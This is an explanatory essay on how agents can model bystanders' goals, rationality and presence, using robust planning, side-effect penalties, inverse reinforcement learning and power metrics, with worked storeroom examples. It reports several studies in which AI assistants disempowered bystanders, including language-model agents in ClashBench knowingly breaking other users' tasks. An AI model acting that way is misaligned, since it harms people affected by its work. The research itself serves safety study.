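# Constructing uncertainty sets over other agents' goals, rationality and presence

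## Why an agent needs a set of bystander models

An uncertainty set is a collection of hypotheses that a decision-maker considers together because the evidence does not single out one of them. Engineers build such sets for physical quantities, such as the wind a drone may meet, but the hypotheses can also concern people. A robot or software agent often works among others whom nobody has described to it, and it may not know what they want, how well they pursue it, or whether anyone is there at all. A bystander here is any person or agent, other than the acting agent, whose interests the agent's actions can affect. It is hard to build a set of hypotheses about bystanders that is wide enough to protect them and still narrow enough to let the agent do its job.

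Agents can do a good deal of harm to bystanders without anyone intending it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained AI assistants to help one user in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander, whose goals the assistant could not observe. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant moved at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on its powers and training objective. The 96 per cent figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three time steps, which it did repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

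Language-model agents behave in a similar way on shared computers. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models tasks that needed a resource, such as disk space or a meeting room, which someone else's task was already using. In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent finished its own task and left the other one broken. The agents had the technical privileges to stop the other task, but could not tell from those privileges who owned it or whether stopping it was acceptable. Adding an instruction to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate only to 38.2 per cent. The benchmark is a stress test, so these rates do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

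Ignorance explains only part of this interference. The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 per cent of runs, and they interfered on purpose more often in those runs. Knowing more about bystanders will not improve an agent that gives them no weight, so a set of bystander models is for an agent that gives them weight but does not know what they need.

### The basic definitions

The standard mathematical model of a task such as a robot carrying a parcel across a storeroom full of crates is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and the probabilities of each starting state. In the storeroom, a state consists of the positions of the robot and every crate, and an action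 is a move or a push. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and "plan" will do as a plain word for it. The value function of a policy gives, for every state, the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, starting from state s

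Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

A bystander also has a value function. What the bystander wants determines the rewards, and how reliably they act on it determines the policy. The formula then gives how well the bystander can expect to fare from whatever state the robot leaves behind. A bystander model is one complete hypothesis about whether the bystander is present, what they want, and how reliably they act on it. Reliability matters because crates in front of a door barely hinder someone who promptly walks round to another door, but greatly hinder someone who keeps pushing at the blocked one.

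An uncertainty set M is the collection of bystander models that the agent takes into account when it plans. If U(π, m) stands for the value of plan π when model m is true, with harm to the bystander already subtracted, then the worst-case rule is to choose the plan with the highest value of

min U(π, m), over all m in M

For each plan, the agent finds the least favourable model in the set M, then picks the plan that does best under its own least favourable model. Coverage is the property that the true model lies in M (or, where chance decides what is in the set, the probability that it does). If the true model is in M, the plan's real value cannot fall below the minimum that the agent computed, but otherwise there is no such guarantee.

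The same worst-case rule appears in the theory of robust MDPs, in which a set of possible transition probabilities replaces a single estimate. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule can be too cautious because it treats the environment as an adversary, whereas the wind, for example, does not depend on a drone's policy. Most bystanders are like the wind in this respect, since they have their own business and no interest in spoiling the robot's plan. The case for the worst-case rule therefore depends on how much harm would come from being wrong, weighed against what is lost by doing nothing.

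### Putting other agents' values into the reward

The most direct way to make an agent heed bystanders is to add a term for them to its reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, work with a simplified sequence of events. The acting agent carries out its task until it reaches a terminal state s′, where its part ends, and then others act in the world it has left, each following a fixed policy. The acting agent has a finite list of value functions V that these others might have, with a probability P(V) for each. The list is flexible: its entries may belong to several different agents, or they may be rival guesses about a single one. On every step before the last, the agent receives its ordinary reward r times a weight w₁. On the last step it receives

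w₁·r + γ·w₂·F(s′)

where F measures how good the final state is for the others. Alamdari and colleagues call the two weights "caring coefficients". With w₂ = 0 the agent is oblivious to everyone else, and with w₁ = 0 it disregards its own reward. They give F three alternative forms:

- The expected value: the sum of P(V)·V(s′) over the list.
- The worst case: the smallest V(s′) among all value functions with P(V) > 0.
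- Losses relative to the start: the sum of P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state. Making somebody worse off than at the start lowers the agent's reward, and making somebody better off earns nothing extra.

These forms can lead to different behaviour even when the list and the probabilities stay fixed. The conference version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) describes a room with six entrances and a doll that six agents, entering one at a time, all want to play with. The first agent has to decide where to leave the doll. Under the expected value, the best plan is to leave it as close as possible to the majority of the agents. Under the worst case, the best plan is to minimise the distance for the agent furthest away. If only losses count, the first agent puts the doll back where it found it, because any move would make things worse for agent 6.

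The content of the value functions matters as much as how the agent combines them. In the same paper's kitchen example, preparing food contaminates the room, and the next cook has an allergy and cannot use a kitchen that has been cleaned but not disinfected. An agent that assumes the next cook is like itself takes only one step, to clean. With the right value function, it takes two steps to disinfect, and the next cook loses nothing. The agent's own needs and abilities are therefore a poor substitute for a bystander model, at least where the bystander's differ.

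The clearest numbers come from an experiment in the 2021 version, in a grid world called Craft-World. Two agents each have to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a factory, and leave, but there is only one key. Because both agents act at the same time, Alamdari and colleagues here give the acting agent a share of the other's reward at every step, instead of a value function at the end. The second agent follows a fixed script. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and the second agent loses 100 if it can never get the key. With w₁ = 1, the outcome depends on w₂ as follows.

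| Weight on the second agent (w₂) | Acting agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Sum | What the acting agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| about 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key on its way out |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Waits and lets the second agent use the key first |

Returning the key lowers the acting agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so the acting agent returns it once w₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting lowers the acting agent's reward by a further 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so the acting agent waits only when w₂ exceeds 1. A very slight concern for the other agent therefore removes nearly all of the damage, and greater concern only shifts losses from the second agent to the acting agent.

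That encouraging result depends on knowledge that a real agent would seldom have. The acting agent in Craft-World knows that a second agent exists and knows exactly what it wants. If the acting agent instead assigns only probability p to someone needing the key, returning it saves 90p in expectation, and the agent will do so only if w₂ exceeds 1/(90p). At p = 0.01 the necessary weight is about 1.1, a hundred times higher than when the agent is certain, so an agent that cares about others can still fail to return the key because it doubts anyone needs it.

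The method has other unresolved problems. If the other agents' future returns are negative, the agent may have a reason never to finish, because finishing triggers the penalty. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under the expected-value form when there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is sure to finish. They also note that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that it may be hard to choose caring coefficients that correct for this.

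### The worst case depends on who is on the list

The worst-case form takes the minimum over every value function V with P(V) > 0, so a value function with probability one in a billion counts as much as one with probability one half. The distribution affects the result only through its support, meaning the hypotheses whose probability is not exactly zero. Whoever decides which hypotheses get probability zero therefore in effect decides what the agent will do. Many ordinary probability distributions are never zero, and with one of those the minimum covers everything the model can express.

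*Be Considerate* offers no method for making this decision. In the 2021 version, Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to acquire, represent or compute with a realistic distribution, though they mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources. In a workshop paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues add that an agent with an inappropriate distribution might cause more side effects "in a misguided effort to help others". In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) applied the same formulas to AI agents in general, but still assumed that the set of value functions and its probabilities were already available.

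A companion method for symbolic planning, where states are lists of true statements, has the same gap. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues) scores a plan by the total weight of the other agents' goals it makes unreachable. In its example, a robot truck spills oil on every cell it crosses, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. The direct route to the factory blocks all three of the animals' goals: a tree and some wood for a beaver, and a fountain for a raccoon. If the truck cleans up three cells, only one goal is blocked. The raccoon can then still reach the fountain, but not by its usual path, so counting spoiled routes gives two, while counting lost goals gives one. Both counts start from a list that somebody wrote beforehand, so a fox missing from that list would add nothing to either.

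An assistant can try to protect bystanders' freedom of action without a list of their possible goals, but it still needs to know that they are there and what actions they can take. Yang and colleagues concede that this requirement may be unrealistic when there are several bystanders. In their preliminary experiment, the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence over events. Across 106 layouts in which an assistant that served only the user's influence had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's influence in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also left the user significantly worse off.

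### The storeroom

The storeroom example shows how much the robot's choice of plan depends on its set of bystander models. The robot has three plans. The shortcut earns a task reward of 10 and pushes a stack of crates against the east door. The detour earns 7 and leaves a few crates partly in front of the west door. Waiting earns 0 and moves nothing. The robot cannot see behind the shelves, so it considers four hypotheses. The entries under each plan are task reward minus harm, assuming both can be measured on the same scale.

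| Hypothesis | Probability | Shortcut | Detour | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there | 0.70 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Someone wants the west door | 0.15 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Someone wants the east door | 0.14 | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| Any movement of the crates would hurt someone | 0.01 | −10 | −13 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | | **8.12** | **6.20** | **0** |
| **Worst case over all four** | | **−10** | **−13** | **0** |

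The expected value of the shortcut is 0.70·10 + 0.15·10 − 0.14·2 − 0.01·10 = 8.12, and that of the detour is 6.20. A robot that maximizes expected value therefore takes the shortcut. It would make the same choice if it counted only losses relative to the start, because no plan in this example leaves a bystander better off than before.

A robot that plans only for its single best guess would also take the shortcut, but for a worse reason. Its best guess is that the room is empty, so it assigns no penalty to blocking a door. Suppose the probability that someone wants the east door rises from 0.14 to 0.34 and the probability of an empty room falls to 0.50. An empty room is still the best guess, so this robot still blocks the door. But the expected value of the shortcut has dropped to 5.72, below the detour's 6.20, so a robot that weighs all four hypotheses switches to the detour. This is the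 basic argument for planning against more than one model. The example also shows how much the choice can depend on probabilities that nobody has measured, and whether an agent should rely on a single assignment of them is itself disputed.

Under the worst-case rule, the robot waits because of the last row alone, which holds the lowest value for both of the other plans. That row has a probability of 0.01, but the result would be the same if it were one in a million. A smaller weight on harm would not lead the robot to take the detour, which a cautious person might well pick. Both active plans do 20 units of harm in the last row, so the shortcut, with its higher reward, always has the better worst case of the two. As the weight on harm falls below one half, the robot switches directly from waiting to the shortcut. The rule never selects the detour while the last row remains, and a plausibility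 threshold, a cut-off on probability or likelihood, determines which rows remain.

A larger set is not always safer. A delivery robot could protect everybody by never moving, but it would then deliver no parcels. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if an agent does not know which reward function it should serve and cannot learn more, every policy loses at least half of its value in the worst case. Minimising the worst-case shortfall becomes infeasible when the set of candidate reward functions is large enough. To act and still keep some guarantee, an agent has to leave out some hypotheses, and it needs defensible grounds for each omission.

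### The order of work

The rows and numbers in the storeroom table are assumed. In practice, a designer has to produce them, and the steps have a natural order.

1. List the goals that a bystander might have. This step puts the two doors in the table, and an oversight here would leave out a fire hatch.
2. Bound the bystander's rationality, since the harm from a blocked door depends on what the person behind it will do next.
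3. Allow for presence. An empty room is a hypothesis like any other, and in the storeroom it holds most of the probability.
4. Choose the form of the set: a plain list of models, a set of probability distributions over them, or a set of transition probabilities inside an MDP.
5. Cut the set with evidence, such as footsteps or a door that someone has just used.
6. Decide how large the set should be, which means deciding how much risk of leaving out the truth is acceptable.
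7. Test the set, above all against bystanders who match none of its members.

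## Listing the goals a bystander might have

A designer can write a list of candidate goals by hand, copy it from the agent's own rewards, generate it at random, infer it from what people do, or try to cover everything that anybody might want. Each method rests on different assumptions about bystanders and misses different goals. Under the worst-case rule, trying to cover everything can make the agent treat every change to the world as equally harmful, even though it seems cautious.

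### Written lists and borrowed rewards

Other people can read a handwritten list and object to it, but the list is limited by its writer's foresight. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual practice as a tedious cycle in which designers adjust the reward by hand, a little at a time. This does not protect anyone from side effects that the designers have neither foreseen nor observed.

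*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) has the agent use itself as the model of others. The agent learns by trial and error how good each situation is for itself. It then imagines swapping places with the other agent, estimates how good that situation would be for itself, and uses the estimate as the other agent's value. A selfishness weight balances the two values. At 1 the agent ignores the other agent's value, and as the weight approaches 0 it considers only that value.

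In one of their grid worlds, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays operative. A wholly selfish robot often harmed the cat, which also removed the only danger to the robot. Robots with a lower selfishness weight harmed the cat less, though they learned more slowly and survived less well. Nobody had told these robots that cats dislike being harmed, but they generalised from what the cat could do to them.

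The method works for harms that both parties would suffer, and fails where their needs differ. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would do nothing for a cat. Similarly, in the storeroom, a robot that never needs to leave would place no value on either door, so it would see no harm in blocking both. Bussmann and colleagues also coded the swap by hand and gave the robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of view. The method also produces only one guess, while an uncertainty set should contain several. They suggest using it as a starting assumption when an agent meets a new kind of agent, which seems about right.

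### Random goals and future tasks

Another approach is to give up on guessing what others want and protect the ability to pursue many arbitrary goals. Attainable utility preservation does this with randomly generated rewards. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the agent's reward for taking action a in state s as

R(s, a) − c · average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

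Here R is the task reward and c sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued auxiliary reward i perfectly, and "nothing" means taking no action. The auxiliary rewards can be as simple as a random number between 0 and 1 for every state. They don't have to resemble anything a person wants, because an action that closes off a large part of the world changes the attainable value of many random goals at once, so the penalty still applies.

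Krakovna and colleagues use a more orderly list, with one goal for every state. Each of the equally likely future tasks gives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal state and 0 otherwise. The agent receives a bonus proportional to the average of γ^N over these tasks, where N is the number of steps it would need to reach the goal state. Krakovna and colleagues expect these simple goals to represent complicated ones as well, since an agent that has broken neither of two vases can still do a task that needs both.

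Both methods measure what the agent itself can still do. A robot that can push crates away from the east door loses little by blocking it, but a person who cannot move the crates loses an exit. To protect bystanders, the designer would have to compute the values using the bystander's abilities instead of the robot's.

Protecting its own options can give an agent a reason to interfere with bystanders. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world in which a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. Once the person has eaten it, no future task involving the sushi is possible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. Their remedy is to compare the outcome with what would have happened under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In a deterministic world, the agent's value for each future task is then its value after its own actions or its value after the baseline, whichever is smaller.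 This resembles the losses-only form in *Be Considerate*, which compares the outcome with the starting state instead. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their remedy removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described a harder case, in which a person has a 10 per cent chance of walking in and eating the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi for the person if they come and should not destroy it if they do not, but she had no satisfactory way to express this as a comparison with a baseline.

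### Goals that fit observed behaviour

If the agent can watch a bystander, it can discard goals that do not fit what the bystander does. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to work back from behaviour to the rewards behind it. Usually infinitely many rewards fit, however much behaviour the agent sees. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, therefore work with the whole collection of them, the feasible reward set. For a bystander who follows policy π perfectly in their own interest, it is

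{ R : J(π, R) = max J(π′, R) over all policies π′ }

J(π, R) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward function R. It is the sum, over all states, actions and time steps, of the probability that π takes that action in that state at that time, multiplied by the reward for doing so. For someone who acts imperfectly, the set contains every R for which J(π, R) is below the maximum by an amount between two known limits, L and U.

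*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) spells out what the members look like. In discounted form, R fits the behaviour of a perfect chooser if

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ · Σ p(s′|s, a) · V(s′) − A(s, a) · [1 if the bystander never takes a in s, otherwise 0]

where p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. A is a penalty of any size, zero or more, on the actions that the bystander avoids. V can be any function of the state, within whatever bounds the designer has put on R.

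The freedom of V is a problem for an agent that wants to avoid harm. When these rewards are added up along the bystander's path, the V terms of successive steps cancel and only V(s), for the starting state, remains. V is thus the bystander's value function, which the agent needs in order to judge the state it leaves behind, but the bystander's behaviour does not determine it. Even after the robot has watched somebody walk to the west door a thousand times, a feasible set with wide enough bounds still contains one reward under which displaced crates leave that person 10 units worse off and another under which they leave the person 10 units better off. If A is zero everywhere, all actions are equally good under such rewards, so any behaviour fits. These rewards are peculiar because they compensate the person in advance for any loss that their own next action will cause. A designer can exclude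 them by assuming that rewards depend on the state alone, but observing the bystander cannot establish that this assumption is true.

The same ambiguity remains when people are modeled as choosing with some randomness. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives feasible sets for two such models. In both, the frequency of each action determines one term of the reward but leaves V unconstrained.

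Observation still rules out many goals. Someone who walks past an open east door to reach the west one is probably not trying to leave by the east. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding the behaviour of imperfect people can significantly shrink the set of possible goals. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not need a perfect demonstrator at all. For each person observed, they keep the rewards under which that person falls short of the best by no more than a declared amount. They then intersect these sets, so observing more people can shrink the result but never enlarge it. They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid world with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, and measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the reward they had selected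 from the set. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while a standard method that fits one reward to all the data stayed near 0.55.

The result depends on everyone sharing one true reward, which is reasonable for people demonstrating the same task but doubtful for people passing through a storeroom. If one person heads east and another heads west, the intersection keeps only rewards under which both choices are sensible, and may exclude what each person really wants. A robot should therefore keep a separate set for each person and plan against all of them. Declaring too small a shortfall can also exclude the true reward. No amount of data can rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, because every action is optimal under it.

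Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can learn the feasible set efficiently when the number of states is very large. They instead score each reward by how far the observed behaviour falls short of the best possible under that reward, which replaces a yes-or-no test of whether the reward is feasible. The scores are easier to compute, but somebody has to choose the score at which a reward is dropped from the list.

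### Covering every goal

Heitzig and Potham have developed the most detailed alternative to guessing or inferring individual goals, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They want an AI system to preserve people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. A goal is the set of states in which the person would count it as attained. "Leave by the east door", for example, is the set of all states in which the person is beyond that door, wherever the crates are. The 2026 paper requires coverage, which means every state must lie in at least one goal. In the 2025 paper, every possible course of events must fulfil at least one goal.

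For each goal g, the robot computes the person's capability C_g(s). It is 1 if the current state s is in g. Otherwise it is γ times the expected capability at the next state, or 0 if there is no next state. C_g(s) is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay, given a model of how a person with that goal would act. Individual power, measured in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ, summed over all goals g

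Someone who can choose with certainty among k separate goals has log₂ k bits of power. Coverage ensures that at least one term in the sum equals 1, so power is never negative.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. A person choosing between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2, or one bit. A person choosing between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a sum of 4·(1/2)^ζ. At ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, this sum is 1, or zero bits.

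In the storeroom, suppose that a person behind the shelves could reach either door with a discounted probability of 0.9 if the robot waits. The shortcut blocks the east door completely, and the detour lowers the discounted probability of reaching the west door to 0.6. The person's possible goals are to stay put, to leave by the east door, or to leave by the west door.

| | Wait | Detour | Shortcut |
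|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the shelves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave by the east door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Leave by the west door | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sum of squares | 2.62 | 2.17 | 1.81 |
| **Power in bits** | **1.39** | **1.12** | **0.86** |

Adding a goal that the person could not attain under any of the three plans, such as leaving by a hatch in the roof, changes none of the figures, because its capability is 0 and 0² adds nothing to the sum. Heitzig and Potham require this as an axiom, and it helps to determine the formula. Their other axioms allow the function applied to each capability to be a positive power, a negative power or a logarithm, and only the positive power is defined at zero. A designer can therefore list far-fetched goals without distorting the result. If the robot's own action puts a goal out of reach, the loss still counts, because the goal contributed to the sum beforehand.

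The sum also works with the hypothesis that made the storeroom robot wait under the worst-case rule. If we add the goal "the crates stay where they are" and assume that the person could not put them back, the figure for waiting rises to 1.86 bits and the other two do not change. This makes waiting look better, but the detour still ranks above the shortcut.

Even with coverage, the designer must still choose how finely to divide the goals. Suppose the designer replaces "leave by the west door" with ten goals, one for each place beyond it, all equally attainable. The sums become 9.91 for waiting, 5.41 for the detour and 9.10 for the shortcut, so the shortcut now appears to do less harm than the detour. This problem seems to be open. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and propose listing exactly one goal for each state as a remedy. But their earlier paper warned that single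 states are too specific to serve as goals in complex settings, and that such a list works poorly when the model of the world becomes more detailed.

### Whether to infer what people actually want

Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about what any particular person wants. They argue that people's goals change, that behaviour does not identify them, and that any prediction of them must be uncertain. The freedom of V in the feasible set supports the second point. The robot needs no data about the individual, but it does need a psychological model of what a person would do given each possible goal. Statistical data on people's goals in general may help to draw up the list of possible goals.

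The opposing view comes from work on assistance games, in which an assistant is uncertain about a person's reward function and tries to serve it. Turner and colleagues analyse a version in which the person reveals the true reward function at some later time. They prove that the assistant's best plan balances the reward it collects before then, averaged over all candidate functions, against its ability to serve the true one afterwards. If the person never reveals it, the assistant can do no better than maximise the average, which serves people with unusual wants poorly. Krakovna made a more basic point in the AXRP interview, crediting Rohin Shah. She thought it was probably impossible to measure harmful impact usefully without any information about human values. If an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, the harm depends on whether the water was special to somebody, which cannot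 be determined from the physics of the splash.

According to Heitzig and Potham, assistance games need a true utility function that exists and that the assistant can identify. A bystander's utility function is harder to identify than a user's, because a user wants the assistant to understand, while a bystander may pass through the room once and never address the robot. The case for inference is therefore weaker for bystanders, but it would still be unreasonable for a robot to ignore evidence of a bystander's goal, such as the person carrying a suitcase towards the west door.

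Heitzig and Potham themselves suggest a middle course. The robot keeps the full list of goals but replaces the plain sum with an expected value, giving each goal a probability P(g) that changes as evidence comes in:

log₂ Σ P(g) · C_g(s)^ζ

In the storeroom, equal probabilities would again rank the detour above the shortcut. If the suitcase raises the probability of the west door to 0.7 and leaves 0.1 for the east door and 0.2 for staying put, the sum is 0.53 for the detour and 0.77 for the shortcut, so the ranking reverses. Heitzig and Potham would also let the robot unlearn, so that old evidence counts for less over time. Fast learning and slow unlearning would make the robot resemble an assistant, while slow learning and fast unlearning would bring it close to their original proposal. This approach looks like the most sensible option, as long as the agent sums over the goals instead of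 considering only the worst one.

### Why a worst-case rule cannot take every goal

Suppose a designer who trusts none of these methods puts every possible reward function on the list and applies the worst-case rule. Let d(x) be the probability that the world ends in outcome x under the robot's plan, and d₀(x) the same probability if the robot waits. Suppose also that the bystander behaves in the same way whatever their goal. Expected reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards, so under reward R the plan changes the bystander's expected reward by

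Δ = Σ R(x) · (d(x) − d₀(x))

If an action changes the bystander's reward by Δ under R, it changes it by −Δ under the opposite reward, −R. When the set contains both, any change is a loss of |Δ| under one of them. A robot that clears a blocked door for somebody helps them under R and harms them equally under −R, so its action is judged only by the harm under the worst-case rule.

Now let the set hold every reward function with values between −1 and 1. The least favourable one gives −1 to each outcome that the plan makes more likely and +1 to each outcome that it makes less likely. The loss is then

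Σ |d(x) − d₀(x)|

which is the L1 distance between the two distributions. If the shortcut is certain to replace one arrangement of crates with another, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. For the detour it is also 2, and it is 2 again for a plan that moves a single crate by a centimetre. A plan that disturbs the crates with probability 0.1 scores 0.2. The worst loss depends on how likely the plan is to change something, and not at all on what it changes. With rewards between −10 and 10 the worst loss is 20, which is precisely the harm that both active plans do in the last row of the original storeroom table. Including every goal amounts to adding that row.

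Using the bystander's expected reward instead of the loss relative to waiting gives a different result, but not a better one. Some reward function gives −1 to every outcome, so the minimum expected reward is −1 for every plan. The term for the bystander is then a constant, and the robot takes the shortcut as if nobody else existed.

Ruling out negative rewards does not solve the problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward 1 − R has the same effect as −R, and the worst loss is only halved. Defining goals as sets of states does not solve it either if one of them is "everything stays as it is", because any lasting change takes that goal from certain to unattainable. Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem by adding the goals together.

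Two restrictions help when combined. The bystander's behaviour depends on their goal, and the set includes only goals about the bystander's own situation, such as where they can go, not goals about the exact position of each crate. If the bystander pursues their goal as well as they can, a newly opened door cannot make them worse off under R or −R because they can ignore it, so only a lost or weakened option counts as harm.

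In the storeroom, these restrictions keep the two doors as possible goals and remove the last row. If the certainty of reaching a door is worth 13⅓ units, the shortcut harms someone who wants the east door by 0.9 × 13⅓ = 12 units, and the detour harms someone who wants the west door by 0.3 × 13⅓ = 4 units, as in the original table. The worst cases are now −2 for the shortcut, 3 for the detour and 0 for waiting, and the robot takes the detour. However, someone who needs the crates in their present order no longer has any protection. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna suggested bringing human preferences into this choice, through the features of the world that the measure takes into account or through the weights on different options.

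The result also depends on how the designer scales the reward for each goal. If the designer multiplies the reward of the person who wants the west door by five, the detour's worst case falls from 3 to −13 and the robot waits. If the designer divides the reward of the person who wants the east door by ten, the shortcut's worst case rises to 8.8 and the robot takes it. People's behaviour doesn't show which scale is right. Someone who always chooses the best action walks to the door in the same way however much they want it, and in someone who sometimes errs, a stronger desire is hard to distinguish from greater reliability in choosing.

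Fixed scaling conventions also involve judgements about how much each goal matters. Kim and colleagues require the values of each reward function to be non-negative and to sum to 1, so that shortfalls have a definite meaning. If a designer used this convention to compare harms, a goal satisfied in a single state could have a value of 1 there, while a goal satisfied equally in a hundred states would have a value of only 0.01 in each. Narrow goals would then tend to determine the worst case. Heitzig and Potham scale every capability from 0 to 1, which prevents a "utility monster", a being with desires so large that they outweigh everyone else's. But on that scale, wanting a tidy row of crates counts as much as wanting to escape from a fire. An agent that averages over goals can correct for this by giving the tidy row a low weight. Under the worst-case rule, the designer has to shrink the goal's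 scale or remove it from the list.

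## Setting the range of a bystander's rationality

Besides its list of possible goals, the storeroom robot needs assumptions about how well a bystander pursues a goal. Blocking a door does the most harm to somebody who wants that door and would reliably have walked to it, and less to somebody who moves almost at random and might never have reached it. The same assumptions determine what the robot can learn by watching, because a step towards the west door is much stronger evidence of a careful person's goal than of a careless person's.

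### Two models of imperfect choice

The usual model is Boltzmann choice, which game theorists call quantal response. A person in state s takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(λ·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(λ·Q(s, b)), summed over all available actions b

Q(s, a) is the person's expected total reward after that action, and λ is the rationality coefficient. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and when λ is large the person almost always takes the best action.

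A simpler alternative is ε-greedy choice, in which the person takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. The two models can agree on one decision and differ widely on others, as shown by the probabilities of choosing the better of two doors.

| | Doors worth 1 and 0 | Doors worth 1 and 0.9 | Doors worth 1 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, λ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
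| Boltzmann, λ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.998 |
| Boltzmann, λ = 3 | 0.95 | 0.57 | above 0.999 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A Boltzmann chooser makes many minor mistakes but few serious ones, while an ε-greedy chooser is as likely to walk into a fire as to take a slightly longer route. People make both kinds of error, so a cautious designer might include both in the uncertainty set.

Because λ multiplies Q, doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling λ. A range such as "λ between 1 and 3" is therefore meaningless until the designer fixes the scale of the rewards.

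### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from rationality

Suppose the robot sees a person take one step west. If the person wants the west door and has λ = 3, a step west is worth 1 and a step east is worth 0, so the probability of the step west was 0.95. If the person instead wants the east door and has λ = −3, west is worth 0 and east is worth 1, and the probability of a step west is exp(0)/(exp(0) + exp(−3)), which is also 0.95. The two hypotheses also assign the same probability to every later step, so the robot can't learn which is true by watching longer. It still needs to know, because it should keep the west door clear if the first is true and the east door clear if the second is.

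A negative λ describes someone who systematically does what is worse for them. Most designers rule this out by requiring λ to be at least 0, which is a sensible assumption but is not inferred from the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour if p applied to R produces it. For any behaviour and any reward function, a compatible pair exists, because p can be a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. In the storeroom, this planner would describe a person who always leaves by the west door out of habit, so their behaviour gives no evidence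 of what they want.

This differs from the ambiguity in the feasible reward set, which remains even if the robot knows that the person chooses perfectly. Observing a perfect chooser in enough different environments can remove much of that ambiguity, but more environments do not necessarily help when the planner is unknown.

One might hope that the true explanation is at least the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is not. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and they construct three explanations that take hardly more code than the behaviour itself:

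- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for every action that they were going to take anyway, and greedily collects it.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each of those actions, and greedily seeks the lowest reward.

A realistic account, with human desires and human biases, needs a longer program than any of these. Negating both the planner and the reward in that account gives another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite. This generalizes the λ = −3 case. The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the realistic account the shortest.

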